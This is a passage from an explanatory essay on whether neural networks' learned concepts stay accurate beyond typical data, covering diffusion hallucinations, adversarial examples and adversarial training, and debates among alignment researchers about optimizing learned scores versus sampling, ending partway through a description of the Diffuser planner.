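Diffusion models can also produce things that should not exist, such as hands with six fingers. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) traced one cause using much simpler data. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each cluster. When they used it to generate 100 million new numbers, most fell into the three clusters, but some landed in the gaps between them. A value of 1.5, for instance, is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster centres, so the real distribution would practically never produce it.

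The error arises as the model removes noise. At each step, the network estimates which way a number should move to become more like the training data. The correct direction changes abruptly midway between the first two clusters, since numbers just below 1.5 should move down towards 1 and those just above it should move up towards 2. The network learns a smoothed version of this jump, with only a weak push near the middle, so a few numbers stay in the gap. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, where a mode is one of the clusters. It became rarer with more training data and when they moved the third cluster further from the second.

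The same thing happened with simple pictures. Each training image contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and each shape appeared with a probability of one half. A small fraction of the generated images contained two copies of the same shape. Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of the hands it generated had extra or missing fingers. Interpolation is a plausible explanation, since an image halfway between two hand positions could include fingers from both. But this is less certain than for the numbers, because nobody can write down the true distribution of hands and compare it with what the network learned.

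Samples that ended up in a gap tended to fluctuate more during the last few steps of generation. By discarding the samples that fluctuated most, Aithal and colleagues removed over 95% of the impossible samples in their artificial datasets and kept 96% of the rest. So an error can be detectable even if it never appears in the training data, at least when it has this cause.

The rate of such mistakes in current generators is harder to establish. Aithal and colleagues used small models and small datasets, and more training data made the problem rarer. In the recent experiments with faces, most of the researchers selected their images, so their results show how convincing a generator's good faces are but not how often it produces bad ones. Miller and colleagues removed faces with obvious faults, as did Ivory and Nightingale, and Gray and colleagues used only faces without hats, glasses or hands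 in front of them. Some recent systems do still make small mistakes, such as the badly drawn glasses that Nierula and colleagues found in 2026.

### What a clean sample proves

An unselected sample can put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a generator fails with probability p each time, independently. The chance that n faces in a row are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

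(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For Grace's eight faces, p is about 0.31. A generator that spoiled three faces in ten would still produce eight good ones in a row about 6% of the time. For large samples, p is very close to 3/n, so the limit is about 3% after 100 clean faces and about three in a million after a million.

Ege Erdil's objection concerned failures at roughly this level. In his conversation with Ronny Fernandez about Grace's post, he guessed that at least one or two of every million faces from the website she used would look very unrealistic. Finding no failures in a sample of a million faces would not rule that out, since this would happen about 37% of the time if the true rate were one in a million, and about 14% of the time if it were two in a million. Erdil also mentioned a failure rate of one in a quadrillion. Ruling that out would require about three quadrillion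 faces with no failures, and checking them at a million per second would take about 95 years.

Failures this rare make no practical difference to a website that shows pictures of faces, but Erdil's point was that they matter when a single mistake could be catastrophic. The same sample is also consistent with Grace's position, since she can reply that her claim was about ordinary performance and that a million faces without a failure would be excellent evidence for it.

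The calculation also assumes that checkers recognise every failure in the sample. This is reasonable for a missing nose but not for subtler errors. If checkers noticed only half the failures, the limit from a million apparently clean faces would double to six in a million.

Omissions need a different check, because a million excellent faces could all lack glasses. The same formula works for counting how many faces have them. If none of 300 generated faces wears glasses, the generator produces glasses less than 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. If 5% of the training photographs show glasses, the generator is producing too few. But someone has to think of counting glasses first. Bau and colleagues could find the missing people and fences only because their labelling network already had categories for them.

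All these limits apply only to images produced in the same way as the sample, and not to inputs unlike those in training.

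## Where learned concept boundaries go wrong outside the training data

A change too slight for people to notice can often make an accurate classifier mislabel a photograph. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. How much these examples weaken Grace's argument that learned concepts are accurate depends on why the mistakes occur and whether better training removes them.

### Making an adversarial example

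During training, calculus shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The same calculation, applied to the photograph instead of the weights, shows how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss. Someone with access to the network can then attack it as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and calculate the loss for the correct label.
2. Find out, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
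3. Move every pixel a tiny step in that direction.
4. If the total change now exceeds a chosen limit, shrink it back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the network gives a wrong label or the steps run out.

This procedure is called projected gradient descent. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead.

A simplified network shows why tiny changes are enough. A colour image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the network multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and gives the probability of "cat" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

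150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9,

which is enough to take the probability from 5% to 95%. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.015. The chosen change has almost 400 times the effect of a random one of the same size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over very short distances they behave roughly like one. This is why a test with random noise can suggest that a network is stable when it isn't.

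### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Zack M. Davis (2024) points out in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others too, and that they may even give it the same wrong label. This would be unlikely if the errors came from accidental quirks that each network has wherever its training examples did not constrain it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks have learned real patterns that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With a label y of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image, within some limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.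 A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Suppose a faint stripe pattern is 0.01 brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. The stripes predict the label well, but an attacker can reverse them by changing each pixel by 0.02. Making a cat's ears look like a dog's would take a much larger change. Ordinary training reinforces both features because they predict the label, and it doesn't favor the ears for being harder to change.

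Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, and then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the labels looked random. Yet a new network trained on these photographs classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

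In a harder version, the true label determined the wrong one, so every dog might be labeled as the same other animal. A network that relied on the visible features would have learned these wrong labels and scored close to zero on normal photographs. The new network scored 43.7%, so the imperceptible changes must have contained information that also holds for normal photographs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, replied that the alterations might also contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. Goh found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. They explain the harder version less convincingly, since much stronger visible features there pointed to a different label.

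More recent work supports a mixed account. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and checked whether each adversarial example changed the copies' answers. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, about 64% of the successful examples had almost no effect on the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. The smallest attacks therefore mostly exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones exploit patterns that all the copies have learned.

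Crawford and colleagues found that the quirks are easy to disturb. They built adversarial examples designed not to fool the copies, then applied small random rotations, crops and colour changes. About 86% went back to their correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

The shared patterns are the more serious problem for Grace's argument. Like the cloudy skies in Yudkowsky's tank story, they would mislead a network no matter how many photographs from the same source it was trained on, because relying on them gives correct answers on the training data.

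### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A second explanation is geometric. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with no hidden patterns and an exactly known answer. Each example is a point on one of two spheres in 500-dimensional space, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere the point is on, and it could do this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre is more or less than 1.15.

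"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. But moving random points along the inner sphere by projected gradient descent led to errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were on the sphere itself, so the training distribution covered them in principle, but they were too rare to turn up in a random sample.

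A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the point, after a rotation, and the α's are numbers set by training. A positive score means "outer sphere". The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.3² = 1.69 on the outer one. The network is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. If one α is above 1, the network misclassifies the inner point that lies along that axis, and if one is below 0.59, it misclassifies the outer point.

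After training on a million examples, this network also made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Yet most of its α's were outside the correct range. Gilmer and colleagues report that 325 of the 500 were outside it in one place and 394 in another.

Even if every α is wrong, the classifier can still get almost every random point right. Suppose half are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2. A random point has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. Both sums give the right answer, and the classifier would get fewer than one random point in a trillion wrong. But an attacker can turn an inner point toward the second group until that group has three quarters of the squared length. The sum is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1, and turning the point any further produces an error. The turn is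 only 15 degrees, which moves the point about 0.26, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

Training did not correct the α's because wrong values that cancel on typical points barely affect the average loss. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network from a perfect solution and continued to train it, the average loss kept falling, but within about 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. More data solved this particular problem, and with 50 million fresh examples all 500 α's ended up in the correct range.

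Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on the spheres. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction we call north. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, a region that covers 1% of the sphere extends almost to the equator, and so it is close to most points. If the error rate is μ and the number of dimensions is n, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

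Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in 10 million, it is about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar results for other distributions, provided each class takes up enough of the space.

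This limit constrains real photographs less, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Gilmer and colleagues' check on photographs of handwritten digits supports this. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 away from a typical digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, about five times closer than they had to be at that accuracy.

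The spheres experiment shows that a learned boundary can give 20 million correct answers and still be wrong in most directions, so testing even that many points reveals little about how far a search has to go to find an error. It doesn't show that accurate concepts must have nearby errors, because the result depends on the learning method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, adversarial or otherwise, after training on a modest number of points.

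### Comparing networks with people on unusual cases

An adversarial example looks unchanged to people, but the network classifies it differently. In the opposite failure, which is closer to a false high score, the network treats an image exactly like a photograph of a bird, although people see no bird in it.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such images in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded the activations of one layer, which are the numbers it produces. They then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations in that layer. They call the result a model metamer. Every later layer, including the one that gives the label, produces nearly the same output for the metamer as for the photograph.

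People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, they recognised metamers from the early layers but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for networks that had learned without labels and for networks trained on altered pictures to rely more on shape and less on texture. The procedure only required the metamers to match the photograph's activations in the network, and did nothing to make them look wrong to people.

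Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, which means that much of what each network ignores is peculiar to that network. People may have similar peculiarities, but nobody can test this because nobody can match activations in a human brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable, because some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers much more recognisable.

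Another way to find differences is to choose cases on which several networks disagree. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this with pairs of computer-generated faces in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They adjusted the faces so that a second copy of any network would predict that network's judgements much better than the other networks could. All six networks predicted human judgements almost as well as possible on pairs chosen to cover a wide range of similarity, but one network clearly beat the other five on the pairs chosen for disagreement.

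Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) extended this to 864 people in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. Participants arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and the researchers compared these rankings with those of six networks that shared a design but were trained on different tasks. On random front-facing faces, the networks predicted people's rankings about equally well. On pairs chosen because the networks disagreed about them, some networks predicted people's rankings better than others, and the best network fell further short of the highest accuracy that differences between people allow than it had on the random faces.

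Golan and colleagues warn that accuracy on such pairs is useful for comparing networks but is not an absolute measure of their quality, because the pairs are chosen to be difficult. Still, the results show that testing on random faces could not identify which learned concept of facial similarity would keep matching people's judgments elsewhere, because six different concepts had almost the same fidelity on those faces. Which network did best also depended on the kind of face. A network trained to identify people in real photographs did best on photorealistic faces, but not on synthetic faces shown from different angles.

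Less artificial changes to images also cause errors. Feather and colleagues note that networks trained on photographs have done worse than people on line drawings, silhouettes and images stripped of their coarse detail. Much larger training sets reduce this gap. But among the 26 vision networks the researchers compared, those that did better on unusual images did not have more recognisable metamers. A network can therefore become more reliable on one kind of input unlike its training data without improving on another.

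Using a generative model as a classifier might produce more human-like boundaries. One method adds noise to a photograph, has a diffusion model remove it once for each candidate label, guided by that label, and chooses the label that gives the most accurate restoration. Because restoration depends on the whole picture, a faint pattern that happens to predict the label should have less influence than in an ordinary classifier.

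Guo and colleagues' results partly support the broader idea that learning how images arise makes a network more human-like. A network trained to work out the three-dimensional shape, texture and lighting behind each face was among the best three overall, but the other two were ordinary classifiers. Networks trained to compress and reconstruct faces did well only on some kinds of face. The test concerned similarity and involved no labelling.

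### Training on adversarial examples

The most direct remedy is to include adversarial examples in training, with their correct labels. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose work Davis describes, set this up as a contest. For each training image x with label y, an attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the loss L as high as possible. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make that worst loss low on average:

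minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ no larger than ε ].

In practice, projected gradient descent supplies the attacks, and the program makes new ones as the network changes.

Madry and colleagues used this method on handwritten digits. Attacks on the resulting network seldom succeeded until the distance between the original and altered images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values, reached about 4. By then, many of the changes made sense to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. The ordinary digit network that Gilmer and colleagues tested had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Davis adds that some meaningless specks remained in the altered digits and that other kinds of attack still worked.

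Crawford and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-50, a standard network design, on photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using attacks designed to make the network assign a particular wrong label.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

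Adversarial training made the network far more resistant to small attacks, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs by about six points. The protection mostly disappeared once the attacker could change pixel values by 16/255, or about 6% of the full range. These results come from one network, so they don't establish how well larger ones could do.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether attacks that still succeed against adversarially trained networks also change what people see. They altered photographs of animals to fool various networks, showed each one for a fifth of a second, and had people choose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. Attacks on ordinary networks had little effect on people, but when the attack targeted an adversarially trained network and the altered photograph was at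 a distance of 30 from the original, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal.

The last column of the table shows how much each pixel value would change if that distance were spread evenly over the image.

| | Distance | Share of the typical distance between photographs | Even change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks used to train the network | 3 | 2% | 0.8% |
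| Attacks that changed about 90% of human answers | 30 | 23% | 7.7% |
| Two typical photographs | 130 | 100% | 34% |
| Largest possible distance | 388 | 298% | 100% |

Random changes of size 30 do not affect people's judgements, so the effect came from the direction of the change. The attacks could also target a chosen animal, which people then picked 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of that animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect.

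Gaziv and colleagues showed that human concept boundaries, like those of networks, pass close to ordinary photographs, and that a robust network can locate them. This changes how we should interpret the gap between networks and people. Researchers had assumed that such small changes to an image could not alter what people see, so any network that responded to one seemed to have the boundary in the wrong place. The match is still imperfect, since people needed changes about twice as large as the network did for the same effect. The experiment was also better suited to finding shared boundaries than to finding everywhere that people and networks differ.

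Metamers show some of the other places where learned boundaries go wrong. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers from the last layers more recognisable in every network they tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But the metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attack better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Resisting attack requires a network to ignore changes that people ignore, which it can do without noticing everything that people notice.

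### Whether more training can remove the errors

Davis's post revisits a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a comment on a summary of Christiano's research plans, Yudkowsky named the reliability of learned boundaries as one of their two critical disagreements. He expected training to produce "weird squiggles in the learned function" that a powerful intelligence could find and exploit, and he thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow, then a leading researcher on adversarial examples, a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively. But he did not expect a competitive method without squiggles to exist by the time people were trying to build AI with general human-level abilities.

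Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most images correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The results on the spheres fit Christiano's view quite well. The simple network had the wrong boundary after a million examples and the right one after 50 million. But that network's design could represent the right answer exactly with only 500 α's, which is not true of any known network for recognising animals. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a reason to expect more difficulty elsewhere. If realistic images occupy a thin region of a space with very many dimensions, an image can leave that region in many directions.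 They prove that training on small neighbourhoods around each example then uses data inefficiently, and that increasing resistance to one kind of change can reduce resistance to another.

Davis, who disclaims expertise, concluded in 2024 that removing the squiggles "may prove to be feasible after all". Davis based this mainly on Gaziv and colleagues' experiment. On this view, adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and better methods can correct them, perhaps using more computation. Davis considers the question important because an AI might use a learned score to guide an enormous search through unnatural cases.

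Readers of the post disagreed about how much scale alone would help. One cited a 22-billion-parameter image classifier that relied on shape in 87% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with 96% for people. Another asked whether the improvement came from size or from researchers adjusting their methods to pass that test. The first reader expected larger networks to make mistakes more like people's, but agreed that adversarial examples still exist.

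A more basic objection in the same discussion is that adversarial training needs a defined set of attacks and a correct label for each attacked example. Both are easy to provide for photographs. The trainer picks a maximum distance and assumes that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any change within that distance. Changes of size 30 altered what people saw in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, but the assumption is safe for the much smaller changes used in training.

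Neither requirement is easy to meet for values. If the "attacker" is a very capable AI searching for the best possible future, the set of attacks includes anything the AI could bring about. And no known measure of distance guarantees that two nearby futures are about equally good. Changing one digit in a drug dose barely alters the text of a treatment plan, but it can kill the patient. The trainer could ask people to label each new case instead, but that would be slow, and people may also misjudge cases chosen to mislead them.

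Another reader suggested that some boundaries may have no smooth shape to learn. For instance, tiny changes to a business plan can have large effects on whether the business succeeds. Someone replied that every plan still has a correct answer, and that failing to learn it would be a limitation of the method. Both can be right, because every plan may have a correct answer while the boundary is so intricate that the answer for one plan can't safely be applied to similar plans. Adversarial training is practical for photographs because it can assume that very similar photographs share a label.

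## Typical examples and highest-scoring examples

Nate Soares replied to Grace's comparison, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Readers took this to mean that an AI pursuing a goal will look for whatever fits the goal best, however atypical it is.

The line set off a long argument among readers of Grace's post in October 2022. A commenter called cfoster0 thought it was confused to ask a network for "the faciest possible thing". To a machine-learning researcher, this would mean the face at the densest point of the generator's latent space, the space of random numbers from which it makes pictures. cfoster0 found that point in StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN2, by setting all the numbers to zero, and got an ordinary human face. cfoster0 guessed that Soares instead meant the image that maximises a classifier's score for faces, and asked why that mattered,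 since nobody uses a face generator that way.

### Four things that "most face-like" could mean

Let p(x) be the probability of an image x according to a generator, and let p(face | x) be a classifier's probability that x shows a face. People can then get an image in four different ways:

- **A sample from p(x)** is a random draw in which each image turns up as often as its probability implies.
- **A sample from p(x | face)** is a random draw from the images that have the label "face". By Bayes' rule, p(x | face) = p(face | x) × p(x) / p(face).
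- **The densest image** is the x with the highest p(x). Density means probability per unit of volume, which replaces plain probability when x can vary continuously.
- **The highest-scoring image** is the x with the highest p(face | x), or the highest value of some other learned score. How often such an image occurs plays no part.

An invented collection of images shows how far apart these can be.

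| Images | Probability of each image | Classifier's p(face \| x) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 portraits | 1 in a million | 0.99 |
| 499,000 landscapes | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| One blank image | 1 in a thousand | 0 |
| One strange pattern | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.9999 |

A sample from p(x) is a portrait half the time, and a sample from p(x | face) is a portrait 99% of the time. The most probable single image is the blank one, a thousand times as probable as any particular portrait. The highest-scoring image is the strange pattern, which would almost never appear in a sample from either distribution.

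The faces on Grace's example website are samples from p(x), the distribution learned by a generator trained only on faces. Typing "a face" into an image generator gives roughly a sample from p(x | face). cfoster0 tried to produce the image with the highest probability density by setting the input to zero, and Soares was talking about the highest-scoring image.

### Why the most probable example is not typical

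StyleGAN2 starts from 512 random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability density is highest at the centre, where every number is zero, and at distance r from the centre it is proportional to e^(−r²/2). But the square of each number averages 1, so r² averages 512, and a sample typically lies about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the centre. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7.

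The centre is e²⁵⁶, or about 10¹¹¹, times as dense as a point at the typical distance. Yet the chance that a sample lands within even half that distance is less than one in 10⁷², because halving the radius of a ball in 512 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. The higher density near the centre is not enough to make up for the smaller volume.

The same thing happens with sequences. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher who joined the argument, similarly remarked that the most probable essay is a single word or, if we correct for length, one word repeated over and over.

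Points near the centre can also be poor inputs. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) considers a 100-dimensional latent space, where samples lie about 10 from the centre. The midpoint between two samples lies only about 7 from it, more than four standard deviations below the usual distance, and generators tended to produce weak images from such midpoints. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) likewise got better pictures from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion by keeping the starting noise near its usual distance from the centre. So the ordinary face that cfoster0 found at the centre is due to StyleGAN2-ADA itself rather than the high density there.

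The densest starting point also doesn't have to produce the densest image. Suppose a generator draws one number z from a bell curve and outputs x = e^z. The densest z is 0, which gives x = 1. But the generator squeezes its outputs together below 1 and spreads them out above it, so the density of x peaks at about 0.37, which comes from z = −1. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) found a similar difference in real images. Density over pixels depended on how smooth a picture was, while density over a network's features depended more on what the picture showed. "The most probable face" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify which numbers describe a face. Sampling avoids this problem because a random draw gives the same pictures however we describe them.

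### What the densest images look like

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability density. An exact search would have taken far too much computation, so they used an approximation that is exact only for data that follow a bell curve. They ran the generator as usual down to a chosen level of noise, then left out the random part of each remaining step.

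Switching at a high noise level produced blank images. Switching at a moderate level produced cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and switching at a low level produced blurry pictures. In a test on CIFAR-10, the image found this way had a higher density than all 512 ordinary samples, whatever the noise level.

The next table gives the average density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher density. The numbers can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

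| Training photographs | Ordinary samples | High-density images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 pixels wide | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 pixels wide | 0.77 | −1.15 |

A face image of this size has 196,608 values, so a gap of about 5 bits per value makes the density of a typical high-density image roughly 2^987,000 times that of a typical sample. Even so, the generator never produces these high-density images in normal use.

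Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring photographs of faces always raised their density, and that more blur raised it further. Density had a 97% correlation with how small each image's compressed file was. That figure probably overstates the relationship for ordinary photographs, because six sevenths of the images in the test were blurred, some heavily. Stable Diffusion produced the same kinds of cartoons and blurry images.

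cfoster0 had said that zeroing the starting numbers would give a normal face from a diffusion model too. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, make that doubtful. Shrinking a diffusion model's starting noise keeps the subject of the picture but steadily removes detail, and they found that a small step in this direction raises the density of the finished image for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those tested in a larger one. A zeroed diffusion model would more likely give a smooth, simplified face than a photograph.

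### High density for unrelated images

A generator can assign high density even to images of a kind absent from its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. A flow is a generator whose steps can all be reversed, so the density of any image can be calculated exactly. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher density, so the flow gave the house numbers a much higher density. A flow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers a higher density than faces, as did two other kinds of generator when trained on CIFAR-10 and compared on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. Yet the CIFAR-10 flow's own samples resembled its training data.

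By contrast, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. A bell curve illustrates a possible reason. If we fit one to widely scattered data, data packed tightly around the same centre gets a higher density than the original data, because it sits near the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect in a simplified flow partly to this kind of difference in spread.

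Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a generator can give such images a high density and still never produce them. The chance of landing in a region is roughly its density times its volume. They describe a mixture of two clusters in three dimensions. The main cluster is a thin sheet, with width σ in two directions and a tiny thickness ε in the third. The stray cluster is a thin thread, with length σ and thickness ε in the other two directions, and it holds only a fraction δ of the probability. The ratio of the stray cluster's peak density to the main cluster's is about

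δσ/ε.

If σ is 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in a billion, the thread is 1,000 times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from it. Simple images resemble the thread because they can vary in fewer ways.

The preference for simplicity seems to come more from the networks than from the data. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network, and nearly all of them ranked simple images highest. They then retrained two generators on a single complicated photograph, the one the original networks had ranked lowest. The retrained generators' rankings still correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with those of the same generators trained on the full dataset. The effect persists in flows, and Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes to correct it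 by perturbing images more when they resemble the training data less.

Preferring simple images can be correct. There are far fewer simple images than complicated ones, so a blank picture might be more probable than any particular photograph. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that ordinary photographs differ enormously in probability density, with sparse images at the top and dense textures at the bottom. Unlike the starting numbers, photographs therefore don't lie in a thin shell of nearly equal density. But a generator trained on animals and vehicles should give almost no density to house numbers, and the networks were wrong about those.

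These results extend Soares's worry to density, which he did not mention. Density is also a learned score, in this case for how realistic an image is. Generators produce convincing images by sampling according to this score, but searching for the highest-scoring image would produce a blank or blurry one.

### What Gao and Cannell disagreed about

Gao defended Soares's reading. He argued that someone who wants to write an excellent essay needs to know which essay is best, not which is most probable. Similarly, an AI that acts on values has to identify the states of the world that score highest on those values.

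Jacob Cannell, another commenter, restated Grace's analogy in terms of two functions. One turns random noise into realistic faces, and the other turns a predicted future into a score close to the one a human would give. Cannell argued that since machines learn the first so well, they can probably learn the second. Gao replied that the two are very different. A face generator is comparable to a function that produces typical states of the world, whereas a score is used to choose between states. The score has to stay accurate while something searches for the states that score highest, which is much harder than modelling typical cases.

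Cannell answered that diffusion models produce good faces without maximising a face score. Maximising an image classifier's output had produced the hallucinatory pictures of Google's DeepDream, and a network trained only to recognise good essays doesn't contain enough information to write one. Diffusion models instead combine a model of what images are like with a network that relates images to text. A planner could likewise combine a model of realistic futures with a learned judgement of which are good.

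Gao accepted that staying close to the training data keeps images realistic, but said that this sacrifices some quality for typicality. The loss in quality is small for faces, which are common in photographs, but Gao expected it to be large for a generator trained without any. Gao thinks the loss would also be large for planning, because most good futures would look very strange to us now. Cannell answered that a planner could move beyond its original data by continually retraining on the results of its own plans.

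Bayes' rule helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a generator sometimes produces fakes, which a classifier wrongly labels "good". Because the classifier's probability can never exceed 1,

share of fakes among samples labelled "good" ≤ share of fakes among all samples / share of all samples labelled "good".

If one sample in a million is a fake and one in ten gets the label, at most one labelled sample in 100,000 is a fake. This supports Cannell, because the classifier can be completely wrong about the fakes without doing much harm. But if the standard is so demanding that only one sample in a million gets the label, every labelled sample could be a fake, which supports Gao. Sampling protects against false high scores as long as the generator already produces the results we want reasonably often.

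Gao is therefore right that realistic faces are weak evidence that a score is reliable, but Cannell is also right that a system can use an unreliable score and still give good results. Neither point shows how future AI systems will choose their actions. Cannell's argument depends on whether planning by sampling can compete with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward. Another reader objected that sampling from human examples cannot take a system past human performance, and that developers who want more will use reinforcement learning.

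### Planning by sampling

Cannell was not sure whether anyone had tried it, but five months earlier Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) had described Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates plans, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. The usual approach is to train a network to predict the effects of actions, then search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. A powerful search tends to find sequences that exploit the network's mistakes, and Janner and colleagues note that these plans often look more like adversarial examples than good plans.

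Diffuser learns instead from recorded trajectories, each a table of the situations that a robot or simulated body went through and the actions it took. To make a plan, the program

1. fills a table with random noise;
2. removes a little of the noise, using what the network has learned about realistic trajectories;
3. nudges the table in the direction that raises a predicted reward;
4. resets the first entry to the present situation;
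5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, carries out the first action, and plans again.

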